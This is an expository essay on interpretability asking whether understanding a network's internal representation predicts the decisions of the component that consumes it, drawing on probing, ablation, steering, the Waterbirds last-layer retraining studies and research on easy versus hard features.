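# Does understanding a representation tell us how the system that consumes it will decide?

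## Representations, the parts that consume them, and what it means to explain a decision

In machine learning, a representation is a vector of numbers that a neural network computes from an input before producing its output. An image classifier turns a photograph into such a vector before it picks a label, and a language model computes one for each fragment of text at every layer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, can often establish that a layer's vectors contain, for example, the grammatical number of a noun or the position of a piece on a game board. But a later part of the system turns the vector into a label, a sentence or a move, and that output is what does good or harm. Anyone who wants to vouch for a system by looking inside it therefore needs to know how much of the decision an account of the vector explains.

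### An encoder and a consumer

The simplest way to pose the problem is to cut the system in two. An encoder h takes an input x and computes the representation h(x). A consumer c takes that representation and produces the output y, so that

y = c(h(x)).

The philosopher Harding (2023) uses this picture in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, calling the encoder the "upstream" system and the consumer the "downstream" system. The cut between them can fall in many places. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the layers below the cut are the encoder and the layers above it are the consumer. Moving the cut up one layer makes the consumer's bottom layer the encoder's top layer.

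Consumers come in several kinds. The simplest is a head, a small component, often a single linear layer, that someone later trains on a frozen representation, meaning one that stays fixed during that training. With a fine-tuned classifier, training also adjusts the encoder. Harding's example is BERT, a language model from 2018, with a linear classifier attached to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The model and the classifier learn together, so the representation can change during training. Where nobody attaches anything, the consumer is the rest of the network, up to and including the step that converts the last vector into probabilities for the next word. In an agent, the consumer is the policy, the rule that turns observations into actions.

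It matters whether the consumer existed when the representation formed. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, points out that transferring a model to a new task requires only that the model contain the right information in a usable format. The new consumer can use that information even if the original model never did.

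### The same representation, different decisions

Suppose two systems share an encoder that maps every input to two numbers, (a, b). Each system has a head that computes a score from these numbers, and the system accepts the input if the score is positive and rejects it if the score is negative. The first head computes 3a + b, and the second computes a + 3b. For an input with the representation (1, −1), the first score is 3 − 1 = +2 and the second is 1 − 3 = −2, so the first system accepts the input and the second rejects it.

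Suppose researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regression that tests whether a property can be read from a representation. The probe recovers a and b perfectly in both systems. Any other analysis of the vectors alone will also give the same result for both, because the vectors are identical. The formula for the mutual information between a property Z and the representation h does not include the consumer c: I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), which is the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known.

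How often the two heads disagree depends on the inputs. Their weight vectors, (3, 1) and (1, 3), are about 53 degrees apart, so if representations point in every direction equally often, the decisions differ on roughly 30 percent of them (53/180). If a and b are equal throughout the available data, both heads compute 4a, and no test on those data can distinguish them.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives a more everyday example. A traveller with a map of Toronto will find the way if they line up its compass rose with a real compass, but will fail just as reliably with the same map if they line it up backwards.

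In a second example, the consumers differ in what they have at stake. Two agents correctly represent the probability of danger as 0.3. One flees whenever the probability exceeds 0.2 and the other only when it exceeds 0.5, so the first flees and the second stays. These choices can both be reasonable. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit by fleeing, which always brings safety, and L units by staying if the danger is real. Fleeing is then worthwhile when the probability exceeds 1/L. If L = 5, the threshold is 0.2, and staying loses 1.5 units on average, more than fleeing does. If L = 2, the threshold is 0.5, and staying loses 0.6 units on average, less than fleeing does. Measuring the shared belief more accurately would not help an observer predict which agent flees.

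The representation itself can also reflect how harmful different errors are. Baker and colleagues note that some creatures may do well with a signal for "a predator is nearby" that errs towards false alarms, since running from nothing is much less harmful than failing to run from a predator. An observer who took that signal for an unbiased probability would misread it, and one who saw only the running could not tell whether the creature's estimate was inflated or its threshold for running was low.

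### Decodable, easy to extract, used, in control

People discussing what a network "represents" often conflate four claims that each need separate evidence: that a property can be decoded, that it is easy to extract, that the consumer uses it, and that changing it controls the output.

To show that a property is decodable, researchers train a probe on labelled activations and test it on examples it has not seen. Beating chance is not enough, because a powerful probe can succeed by learning the task itself. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual safeguard, proposed by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, of training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real property. Even then, the probe may rely on something that merely accompanies the property. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and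 Klein, 2017) gives an example from neuroscience. Classifiers can read the orientation of a striped pattern from scans of the primary visual cortex, although the scans are too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that code for orientation. There are at least three rival explanations for this, and in some of them the classifier uses a quirk of the measurements that need not play any part in how the brain codes orientation.

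Ease of extraction concerns how simple a decoder can be and still succeed. The signals that leave the retina carry information about which object is in view, but no linear decoder can extract it until later stages of the visual system rearrange the signals. Such processing makes existing information more accessible without adding any information about the input. To measure ease of extraction, researchers compare linear probes with more complex ones or use minimum description length, which weighs a probe's complexity against its accuracy. The comparison has to suit the consumer. Harding argues that if the consumer is linear, only linear probes are plausible stand-ins for it, and it cannot use a property that takes a deep network to decode.

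Neither kind of evidence bears directly on use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite studies in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and in which probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much a property mattered. Evidence of use has to come from an intervention, an experiment that changes the activations and measures what happens to the output. Ablation removes information. Given a direction w that a linear probe has found, one can subtract the part of the representation that lies along it,

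h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and see whether the output changes in the way that the loss of that property would predict. Activation patching swaps information instead: researchers record an activation while the network processes one input, insert it while the network processes another that differs in the property, and check whether the output moves towards what the first input would have produced.

Both methods can mislead. Ablating one property may damage another that shares the same activations, so Harding requires that probes for other properties give the same readings afterwards. The system may also have been using a property even if ablating it changes nothing. Hu and colleagues point to networks in which later components partly compensate for an ablated one, by an amount that varies with the input. Yetman compares this to a house set on fire by a grease pan and a lightning bolt at once,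 which would still burn if only one of them were prevented.

The standard experiment for testing a claim of control is steering, which adds a chosen direction v to the activations, h̃ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its original value. The model began to mention the bridge where it otherwise would not, and even identified itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can control the model's output, but not what part it plays in ordinary decisions, when its value is far lower. In a review of later work, Barez and colleagues warn that a steering direction may fail on a different model, task or set of inputs, and that steering can change several features at once. A claim of control therefore needs evidence that steering produces the predicted change over a wide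 range of inputs and leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged.

The numerical example shows how much these results depend on the consumer:

| Intervention on (1, −1) | New representation | Head 3a + b | Head a + 3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1) | +2 | −2 |
| Ablate a (set it to 0) | (0, −1) | −1 | −3 |
| Patch in a = −1 from another input | (−1, −1) | −4 | −4 |
| Steer by adding 2 to b | (1, 1) | +4 | +4 |

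Ablating a changes both systems' scores but reverses only the decision of the system with the head 3a + b. Steering along b reverses only the decision of the system with the head a + 3b. Whether this second system "uses" a for this input depends on whether one counts the score or the decision as its output. Experimenters have to choose between the two and do not always report their choice.

### A dispute over the word

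People disagree about what interpretability can deliver partly because they disagree about what "representation" means. Baker and colleagues sort existing uses of the word into three levels. The loosest counts any internal state that carries information about something as a representation. A stricter use requires the information to be useful and in a usable format, and the strictest requires that the system actually use it. They think no single level is the correct one, because the levels serve different research projects.

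Machine learning mostly follows the permissive usage, in which any intermediate activation counts as a representation. Some philosophers find this usage empty, including William Ramsey, whom Yetman quotes as complaining that the term now covers whatever is causally relevant to the processing, "an utterly vacuous outlook". On Yetman's own account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Harding requires information and use, and also that the state be capable of misrepresenting. Baker and colleagues' example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image shows why one might add this last condition. The person's visual system carries as much information about the position of a cup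 as anyone else's, yet the hand reaches to the wrong side. If representing were only carrying information, there would be no error in the person's visual system.

Ritchie and colleagues criticize a habit they call the decoder's dictum, which is to assume that if information can be decoded from neural activity, that is strong evidence of what the activity represents. They argue that the dictum is false, and they quote neuroscientists who define decoding as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity". Researchers also have no settled usage of the word "representation". In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers, who were unsure which brain activity involves representations. Respondents were readier to describe the brain in causal terms,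 such as "responding" to a stimulus, and their answers differed little between disciplines.

The definition of "represents" affects the answer to the larger question. Under the strict usage, showing that (a, b) represents a requires showing that the consumer uses a, so understanding the representation includes some knowledge of the consumer by definition. What (a, b) represents also depends on what is downstream. If the same encoder is given a head that scores only b, (a, b) no longer represents a, even though its values are the same. The permissive usage is better for asking the question because it separates understanding the representation from knowing how the consumer uses it, and leaves experiments to determine how much the first tells us about the second.

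Even under the strict usage, understanding a representation is not enough to tell us how the system will decide. Both heads in the example use a and b and would pass a test of use, yet they reach opposite decisions about (1, −1). Explaining the decision also requires the weights, or something equivalent.

### What would count as success

We can test an account of a system without settling what "explain" means, by giving the account to someone and checking whether they can predict the system's output on inputs they have not seen. Barez and colleagues similarly define "explanation utility" as the probability that a person predicts the behaviour correctly with the explanation minus the probability without it. The subtraction corrects for cases where anyone could guess the output from the input without the explanation.

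The choice of inputs is at least as important. On data where a always equals b, a person with the wrong head in mind would predict perfectly. A proper test therefore includes inputs deliberately changed so that rival accounts predict different decisions, such as a prompt with a single fact edited. Yetman describes a driver who reaches a school from an unfamiliar starting point. The driver may have a map, or only a habit of turning right that happens to lead there. An observer can't tell which until roadworks block one of the turns.

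Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, make a similar demand of attempts to find beliefs or intentions inside language models. They consider the mapping from internal states to such categories too fragile by itself, and want it tied to severe tests of behaviour across many contexts. Testers can try only a finite number of inputs, so an internal account is still worth having alongside the tests if it lets them correctly predict behaviour on the inputs they did not try.

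The test is different when the consumer has not been trained yet, because there is no output to compare and nothing downstream to ablate. Any prediction of the consumer's decisions has to come from the representation, the training data and the training procedure.

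## Birds and backgrounds: the same features with two different final layers

Waterbirds is a dataset for studying image classifiers that take shortcuts. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues made it in 2019 by pasting birds from one photo collection onto landscapes from another. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The images fall into four groups by bird and background. In the training set, the two groups where bird and background match contain 3,498 and 1,057 images, and the two where they clash contain only 184 and 56. A network that ignored the bird and only told water from land would still label 95 percent of the training images correctly. The background is therefore a spurious feature, while the bird, which determines the label in every image, is called the core feature. Average accuracy can be high even when a classifier fails on the small groups, so researchers report worst-group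 accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained to classify the labelled photographs in the large ImageNet collection, and trained it further on several versions of this dataset. They tested each resulting network on ordinary composites and on the same birds against plain grey.

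| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background match in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Match in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Match in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With 95 percent correlation, the network scores 73.8 percent on ordinary images and 93.7 percent with the backgrounds removed. With 100 percent correlation, it scores only 38.4 percent on ordinary images but 94 percent without backgrounds. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds nearly as well as a network trained only on birds, but the background still determined many of their answers.

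The network trained on grey backgrounds also scores only 75.2 percent on ordinary images. It could not have learned a link between birds and landscapes, so a low score on ordinary images does not prove that a network relies on that link. Unfamiliar scenery may be enough to lower the score. The effect is also not limited to backgrounds. When Kirichenko and colleagues made the landscape the label and the bird the spurious feature, a network trained with 95 percent correlation scored 77.4 percent on ordinary images and 93.1 percent on landscapes without birds.

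### Replacing only the last layer

Removing the background changes the representation as well as the image, so the bird features might appear only when there is no landscape to crowd them out. Testing this requires keeping the images and the representation fixed and changing only the head. Kirichenko and colleagues do this with a procedure they call deep feature reweighting, which later work often calls last-layer retraining.

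They first train the whole network to minimize the average loss on the unbalanced training set. Then they discard the final linear layer and freeze everything below it. They run the frozen network on held-out images with equal numbers from all four groups, about 500 images for Waterbirds, and get a vector of 2,048 numbers for each image. They fit a new linear classifier to these vectors by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They repeat the fit ten times on different balanced samples and average the weights.

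Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent. The starting figure varies slightly between experiments because their training settings differ. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in the training set, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent. The background is good evidence on images like those in the training set, and the new head uses it less.

Training every layer from scratch on the 500 balanced images gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.6 percent, so those images alone cannot account for the new head's performance. The features also did not depend on mismatched examples, since a network trained without any scored 31.9 percent with its original head and 89.9 percent with a retrained one. Performance with the original head was a poor guide to what the representation could support. Across eight training settings, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1 to 76.5 percent before retraining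 and from 88.0 to 93.1 percent after it.

The effect also appears on ImageNet, but it is less complete. In a version with nine broad classes, a head trained on ordinary photographs scored 92 percent on objects against black and 86 percent on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Retraining it on a mixture of ordinary and pasted images improved accuracy on the pasted ones with only a small loss on the originals. Reliance on texture was harder to change. When an object's shape suggests one class and its surface texture another, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classifies by shape in 21.4 percent of cases. Retraining the head on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 percent, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0 to 65.1 percent. Training the whole network on the altered images raised the shape figure to 81.4 percent, so retraining the head alone left much of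 the preference for texture in place.

### A score in two parts

For each test image, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the class score with the scores for the same bird alone and the same landscape alone. They found that

score(bird on landscape) ≈ score(bird) + score(landscape).

They call this logit additivity, a logit being a class score before the network converts it into a probability. A linear head does not guarantee additivity, because the layers below could have combined bird and landscape in any way. Additivity would follow if the representation were itself roughly a sum, h ≈ u + v, with u coming from the bird and v from the landscape, because a head with weights w would then compute w·h ≈ w·u + w·v. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses linear structure in vision-language models, which handle both images and text, to obtain representations that do not vary with the background.

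Let a be the evidence for "waterbird" from the bird and b the evidence from the landscape. A waterbird on land is then the input (1, −1) from the earlier example, which the head a + 3b rejects and the head 3a + b accepts. The two Waterbirds heads differ in the same direction but by less, since even the original head classifies most mismatched images correctly.

The weight that the best classifier gives the landscape depends on how often landscape and label match in the training data. Suppose that the two labels are equally common and that, for a given label, bird and landscape vary independently. The best classifier then adds the log-odds from each. A landscape that matches the bird 95 percent of the time contributes ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 in favour of its usual label. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive the same term for the best classifier that sees only a spurious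 feature. A waterbird whose appearance alone would justify 90 percent confidence in "waterbird" contributes ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. On land the total is 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, so the best guess is "landbird", which is wrong. In balanced data the landscape contributes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the best guess for the same bird is "waterbird".

The representation is the same in both cases, so explaining the different decisions requires knowing the head's weights. The retrained head is a linear probe for the type of bird, and it shows that the type can be decoded with 92.9 percent accuracy even in the worst group. Inferring that the original system handled that group equally well would overestimate its accuracy by 18 points. Listing more of the features in the representation would not have prevented this error, because the landscape can also be decoded, with a worst-group accuracy of about 91 percent in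 later experiments.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) makes this division precise for an idealized case in which each group's representations follow a bell-shaped distribution. Two quantities govern the worst-group error, one for the spurious feature and one for the core feature:

cor(β, Δ_spur) ‖Δ_spur‖ and cor(β, Δ_core) ‖Δ_core‖.

Here β is the head's weight vector and each Δ is the direction in which the feature shifts the representation. We can measure the lengths ‖Δ‖ without knowing the head, but we need the head to measure the correlations, which determine how much of each shift reaches the score.

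### What robust training improves

Before this work, many researchers blamed poor worst-group accuracy on poor representations and tried to train better ones. A leading method, group DRO, minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked whether its advantage came from the features or the last layer. They trained networks with each loss, then gave each network a new last layer fitted to balanced data.

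On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8 percent in the worst group and group DRO scored 90.6 percent. With new heads, they scored 91.1 and 90 percent, so group DRO went from almost 22 points ahead to about one point behind. Across six image and text datasets, no robust method tested kept an advantage of more than one or two points after retraining. New heads also did not improve the best group DRO networks on the benchmarks, which suggests that those networks already weighted their features about as well as possible.

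Architecture and earlier training still made large differences, so the comparison does not show that all representations are equally good. It also exposes a weakness of Waterbirds as a test. A ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet, with no Waterbirds training images, reached 88.2 percent with a new final layer. ConvNext Large, a stronger network with more pretraining, reached 94 percent, and training it further on Waterbirds raised that only to 94.3. Its pretraining data already included many of the bird species as classes. On chest X-rays, retraining the final layer often brought little improvement, perhaps because the original layer already weighted the features well.

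### When the features are missing or mixed

This depends on the core feature being in the representation. Without ImageNet pretraining, the roughly 4,800 Waterbirds training images are too few to teach a network much about birds. A network trained without it had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9 percent, and a new final layer raised that only to 53.9 percent.

The Dominoes datasets test the condition more directly. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and something harder to classify in its bottom half, which is a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the version. The bottom half determines the label, but in the training data the easy digit on top predicts it too. When the digit predicts the label perfectly, the network's worst-group accuracy is 0 percent on all three versions. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted new final layers on balanced data. For the 7s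 and 9s, the new layer reached 99 percent, so the network had learned the harder feature even though its original decisions showed no sign of it.

The results were different for cars and trucks. As a control, the researchers trained a network on the top digits alone, then fitted a head to its features to classify the bottom halves. This control reached 61.4 percent on cars and trucks. The network trained on the full images did about as well, so there was no evidence that it had learned anything specific about vehicles. When the correlation dropped to 99 percent, the retrained heads came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three versions. A few counterexamples were therefore enough for the networks to learn the hard feature. These results don't show which feature a newly trained head will rely on when both are available.

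Noise can also defeat retraining. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a two-layer linear network in which the core feature predicts the label with noise of variance η_core². During training, the spurious feature is a copy of the label with noise of variance η_spu². At test time the copy disappears and only the noise remains. The predictor that minimizes training loss gives the core feature the weight

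α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

and the spurious feature the weight 1 − α.

Suppose the representation is a single number that mixes the two features in these proportions. If η_core² = 1 and η_spu² = 4, then α = 0.8. A new head can restore the core signal to full strength by multiplying the number by 1.25, which gives the spurious noise a weight of 0.25. If the variances are swapped, α = 0.2, so the head must multiply by 5 to restore the signal, and the noise gets a weight of 4. A smaller multiplier would admit less noise but recover less of the signal. Ye and colleagues proved that, in general, if the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the retrained error approaches at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the best possible error. If the core noise is larger, they proved a lower bound that can grow with the same ratio.

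They tested this by flipping labels. With clean Waterbirds labels, training on the dataset improved the retrained head's worst-group accuracy by 1.81 points over ImageNet features alone. With 10 percent of labels flipped, training lowered it by 5.5 points. Training was already harmful at 6 percent, just above the 5 percent of images in which the background is misleading. On Dominoes, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12. Their remedy is to set some features without using the labels and train only the rest. With 10 percent of labels flipped, this kept worst-group accuracy at 92.4 percent, compared with 87.6 percent for ordinary training. Even 87.6 percent is well above what original heads achieve with clean labels, so on Waterbirds the noise reduced the benefit of retraining but did not eliminate it.

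### Separate neurons or shared ones

How much retraining the final layer can help also depends on whether the two features occupy different parts of the vector. Qiu and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data whose core and spurious features were logical functions of separate inputs. The neurons divided into two groups, one for each feature, and retraining worked by lowering the final layer's weights on the spurious group relative to the core group. When the correlation was strong, the spurious neurons persisted even after the network had fully learned the core feature. The evidence for image networks was less direct. Final layers fitted separately to each feature put their large weights on mostly different neurons.

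Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, got a less clear-cut result by intervening on the images. They used Dominoes images, each pairing a digit with a vehicle or other photographed object as the core feature. They replaced either the object or the digit with one from another image and measured how much the output changed. The object accounted for 69.9 percent of the total effect with the original head, 81.6 percent with a retrained head, and 95.6 percent in a network trained without any spurious correlation. Replacing parts of the image is a stronger test than comparing large weights, because two heads can put large weights on different neurons even if every neuron responds to both features.

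Chew and Wang traced the mixing to a step just before the head. A convolutional network computes maps that record where in the image each feature is active, and it usually averages each map into one number. The object and the digit activated different places on the same map, so averaging merged them. Chew and Wang replaced the average with a small attention module, which learns how much weight to give each place, and trained it together with the head. The object's share rose to 95.2 percent. On six datasets, minority-group accuracy was 1.2 to 4 points higher than with retraining the head alone. There was no clear gain on coloured digits, where the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels. A researcher who examined only the maps would have found the two features separate and overestimated how well the original head could use them.

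In an earlier paper, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and concluded that retrained models can do better on the worst group but still be susceptible to spurious correlations.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why retraining helps, because earlier studies had reported gains even from unbalanced held-out data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately for training the network and for retraining the head. Retraining tended to help only when the head's data were better balanced than the network's, and heads fitted to worse-balanced data did worse than the originals. We would expect this from the log-odds calculation. The same representation can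 support a better or a worse head depending on the examples used to fit it, so retraining has no special tendency to find the core feature.

Waterbirds may soon stop being a useful benchmark. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped a measure based on it because the image models it studied, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to pick up the correlation. Spurious correlations are still a problem, though, and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) proposes to reduce it by rescaling a representation so that its components are uncorrelated and vary equally.

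## Easy and hard features: predicting what a new classifier will rely on

Last-layer retraining works because the researcher supplies balanced data, in which the background no longer predicts the label. Most people who train a classifier on top of an existing network don't have such data. If two features both predict the label almost perfectly in their training data, the labels alone hardly determine which one the classifier will use. How strongly the representation carries each feature is a fair guide to which one a new classifier will rely on, but a poor guide to which features a network's existing outputs use.

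### Two features in one layer

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report two facts about a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature is the value of one input, A. The hard feature is the parity of four others,

(W + X + Y + Z) mod 2,

which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The remaining inputs are noise. The two features vary independently and each has its own output unit, so neither can stand in for the other. The network learned both perfectly, judging by strings it had not seen in training.

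To measure how strongly the last hidden layer represents a feature, they predicted each vector h from the feature's value f by linear regression and computed the share of variance explained,

R² = 1 − (average of ‖Wf − h‖²) / (average of ‖h‖²),

after subtracting the mean vector from every h. The easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard feature only around 5 percent, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases*, which returns to the same network.

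Both outputs can still be perfect, as a two-number example shows. If e is the easy feature and f is the hard one, each +1 or −1, the layer might compute (3e, f). The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90 percent of the total. An output unit that reads only the second number still gets the hard feature right every time. The signal is weak, but a large weight can scale it up without amplifying noise, because this example has none.

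Lampinen and colleagues used steering to check that the outputs use both signals. Adding multiples of the difference between the vectors predicted for "feature present" and "feature absent" could flip the network's answer about either feature on every test string without changing its answers about the other. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change. In the example, reversing f changes the layer by 2 and reversing e changes it by 6, so a small disturbance more easily reverses the output for the weakly represented feature.

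### Why the easy feature takes up more of the layer

Part of the reason is that the network learns the easy feature first. A linear probe can read it from an untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy. The easy feature's share of the variance keeps growing long after the network has learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature is improving. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

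A nonlinear feature also has many inequivalent representations. The natural ways to represent a linear feature are all the same up to a linear transformation, but the exclusive-or of X and Y, which is true when exactly one of them is, has no such standard form. A network can compute it by combining "at least one" with "both", or "X without Y" with "Y without X". These intermediate signals are part of computing the hard feature, but a regression on the feature's final value attributes little of these signals to the feature.

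Lampinen and colleagues counted them by regressing the layer on every possible pattern of the relevant inputs, which for four inputs means 16 patterns. The gap stayed large when the network had learned both features together, but it vanished, and in some cases slightly reversed, when the network had learned the hard feature first. So the two causes together account for most of the bias in this small network. The correction requires knowing in advance which inputs matter, and someone studying a language model rarely knows that.

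The bias towards easy features also varies, so one cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Features present in 10 percent of the training data explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of it. Residual networks trained on pictures of single objects represented shape most strongly, although they learned colour first. The small networks ended up slightly favouring the hard feature when trained with one common optimizer and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

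### Variance as a proxy for importance

Many standard analyses treat a signal's variance as a measure of its importance. One is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. Lampinen and colleagues found that the network could still identify the easy feature perfectly from only the top two components, but needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance. A plot of the top two components shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, so anyone relying on it would conclude that the network computes only that feature. Training the network on more easy features pushed the hard one into even later components.

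Comparisons between networks have a related problem. Representational similarity analysis measures the distance between the vectors for every pair of inputs, then correlates two systems' tables of distances. In the layer (3e, f), inputs that differ only in e are 6 apart, those that differ only in f are 2 apart, and those that differ in both are about 6.3 apart. A network that computed only 3e would give distances of 6, 0 and 6, which is nearly the same table. Similarly, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that a trained network that reported both an easy and a hard feature looked much like one trained on the easy feature alone. The 2025 paper also found that networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

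Newer tools have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to minimize the squared error of the reconstruction, which favors capturing high-variance signals first. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explicitly assumes that a feature's magnitude reflects its computational importance, and lists cases where this fails, such as when features interact nonlinearly in later layers. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a language model had to predict which of the names in a sentence came next. The largest feature at the point of decision explained 25 percent of the activation's variance, while the feature most selective for names explained 3.4 percent. All fifteen name-selective features together explained 30.7 percent.

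Interventions help, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same variance-based tools, so they can confirm that a strong feature matters without ever testing a weak one. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the effect another would have had. Ranking features by the effect of ablating them does not fully solve these problems. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranked dictionary features in ten language models this way. In every model where a single principal component accounted for at least 93 percent of the variance, the 50 top-ranked features were less likely than ordinary ones to reappear when the autoencoder was retrained from a different random start.

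Lampinen and colleagues recommend cataloguing a system's behaviour first and then asking which parts of it the known features explain. This would work immediately in the small network, because removing the easy feature would leave the answers about parity intact, showing that the easy feature doesn't explain them. It is much harder when nobody can list everything the system does. The network does use the strong features, but it is a mistake to assume they explain all of its behaviour.

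### What a new classifier does with the same layer

Lampinen and colleagues then trained new classifiers on the representations of these networks. The easy and the hard feature each matched the new label with probability p, independently of each other. They tested the classifiers on inputs where the two features pointed to different labels. When p was low, the classifiers relied on both features about equally. As p rose, they relied more and more on the easy feature, and it made little difference whether the classifier was linear.

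The effect of p probably arises from how often the two features disagree in the training data. They disagree in a fraction 2p(1 − p) of examples, which is 48 percent at p = 0.6, 18 percent at p = 0.9 and 2 percent at p = 0.99. When they rarely disagree, many different weightings fit the data almost equally well, and the training procedure determines which one the classifier learns.

Suppose the features always agree, so that e = f = y for a label y of +1 or −1. A linear head on (3e, f) with weights w₁ and w₂ then reproduces the label exactly whenever 3w₁ + w₂ = 1. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, converges to the solution with the smallest norm, (0.3, 0.1). The easy feature contributes 0.9 to the score and the hard feature 0.1. On a later input with e = +1 and f = −1, the score is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so the new head's decision matches the easy feature. The network's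 original parity output is computed from the same vector but does not depend on the easy feature.

Hermann and Lampinen had earlier found a similar preference in networks trained from scratch, where the representation and its consumer form together. They used images in which shape, texture and colour could each predict the label. In the upper layers of untrained networks, linear probes decoded colour best, then shape, then texture. When two features predicted the label equally well, the trained networks better represented the one that had been easier to decode before training, favouring colour over shape and shape over texture.

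In a task with binary inputs, the network relied more on an easy feature that matched the label 80 percent of the time than on a hard feature that matched it 90 percent of the time. If the two features vary independently for a given label, the log-odds calculation used for Waterbirds gives the hard feature a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 and the easy one ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, so the best classifier would follow the hard feature whenever they conflict.

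Much of the reason may be that the network had only 256 training examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, counting both the bits that describe the predictor and the bits that correct its errors. A predictor that is right 80 percent of the time needs about 0.72 bits of correction per label, and one that is right 90 percent of the time needs about 0.47. If the more accurate predictor uses a harder rule that takes 100 more bits to describe, it gives a shorter total description only after roughly 400 examples (100/0.25). The paper compared the theory's predicted switching points with those of trained networks and concluded that the theory captures the main factors.

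More data of the same kind would not help if the features always predicted the same label. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues on images like those in Dominoes, which pair a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. Both parts predict the label perfectly. Larger networks, ensembles and adversarial training all produced classifiers whose predictions depended entirely on the digit. The 2026 paper reports networks, trained in a different way, that do use the photograph. The preference for the digit therefore comes from ordinary training, since the same kind of data also allows a network to learn to use the photograph.

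### Extractability and counterexamples

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to turn this into a prediction for language models. They began with a puzzle about BERT. Probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90 percent accuracy. Yet a BERT model fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence follows from another classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. In its training data, 90 percent of the pairs with such overlap were labelled as valid inferences, and the other 10 percent were evidence against relying on overlap.

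They hypothesized that two quantities predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use. One is extractability, measured by minimum description length (MDL), which is the number of bits needed to send someone a feature's labels if they already have the inputs and retrain a classifier after each batch. MDL is low when the classifier learns the feature quickly. For a target feature t that determines the label and a spurious feature s, the ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) is above 1 when t is easier to extract. The other is the share of training examples in which s occurs without t, which are counterexamples to using s as a shortcut.

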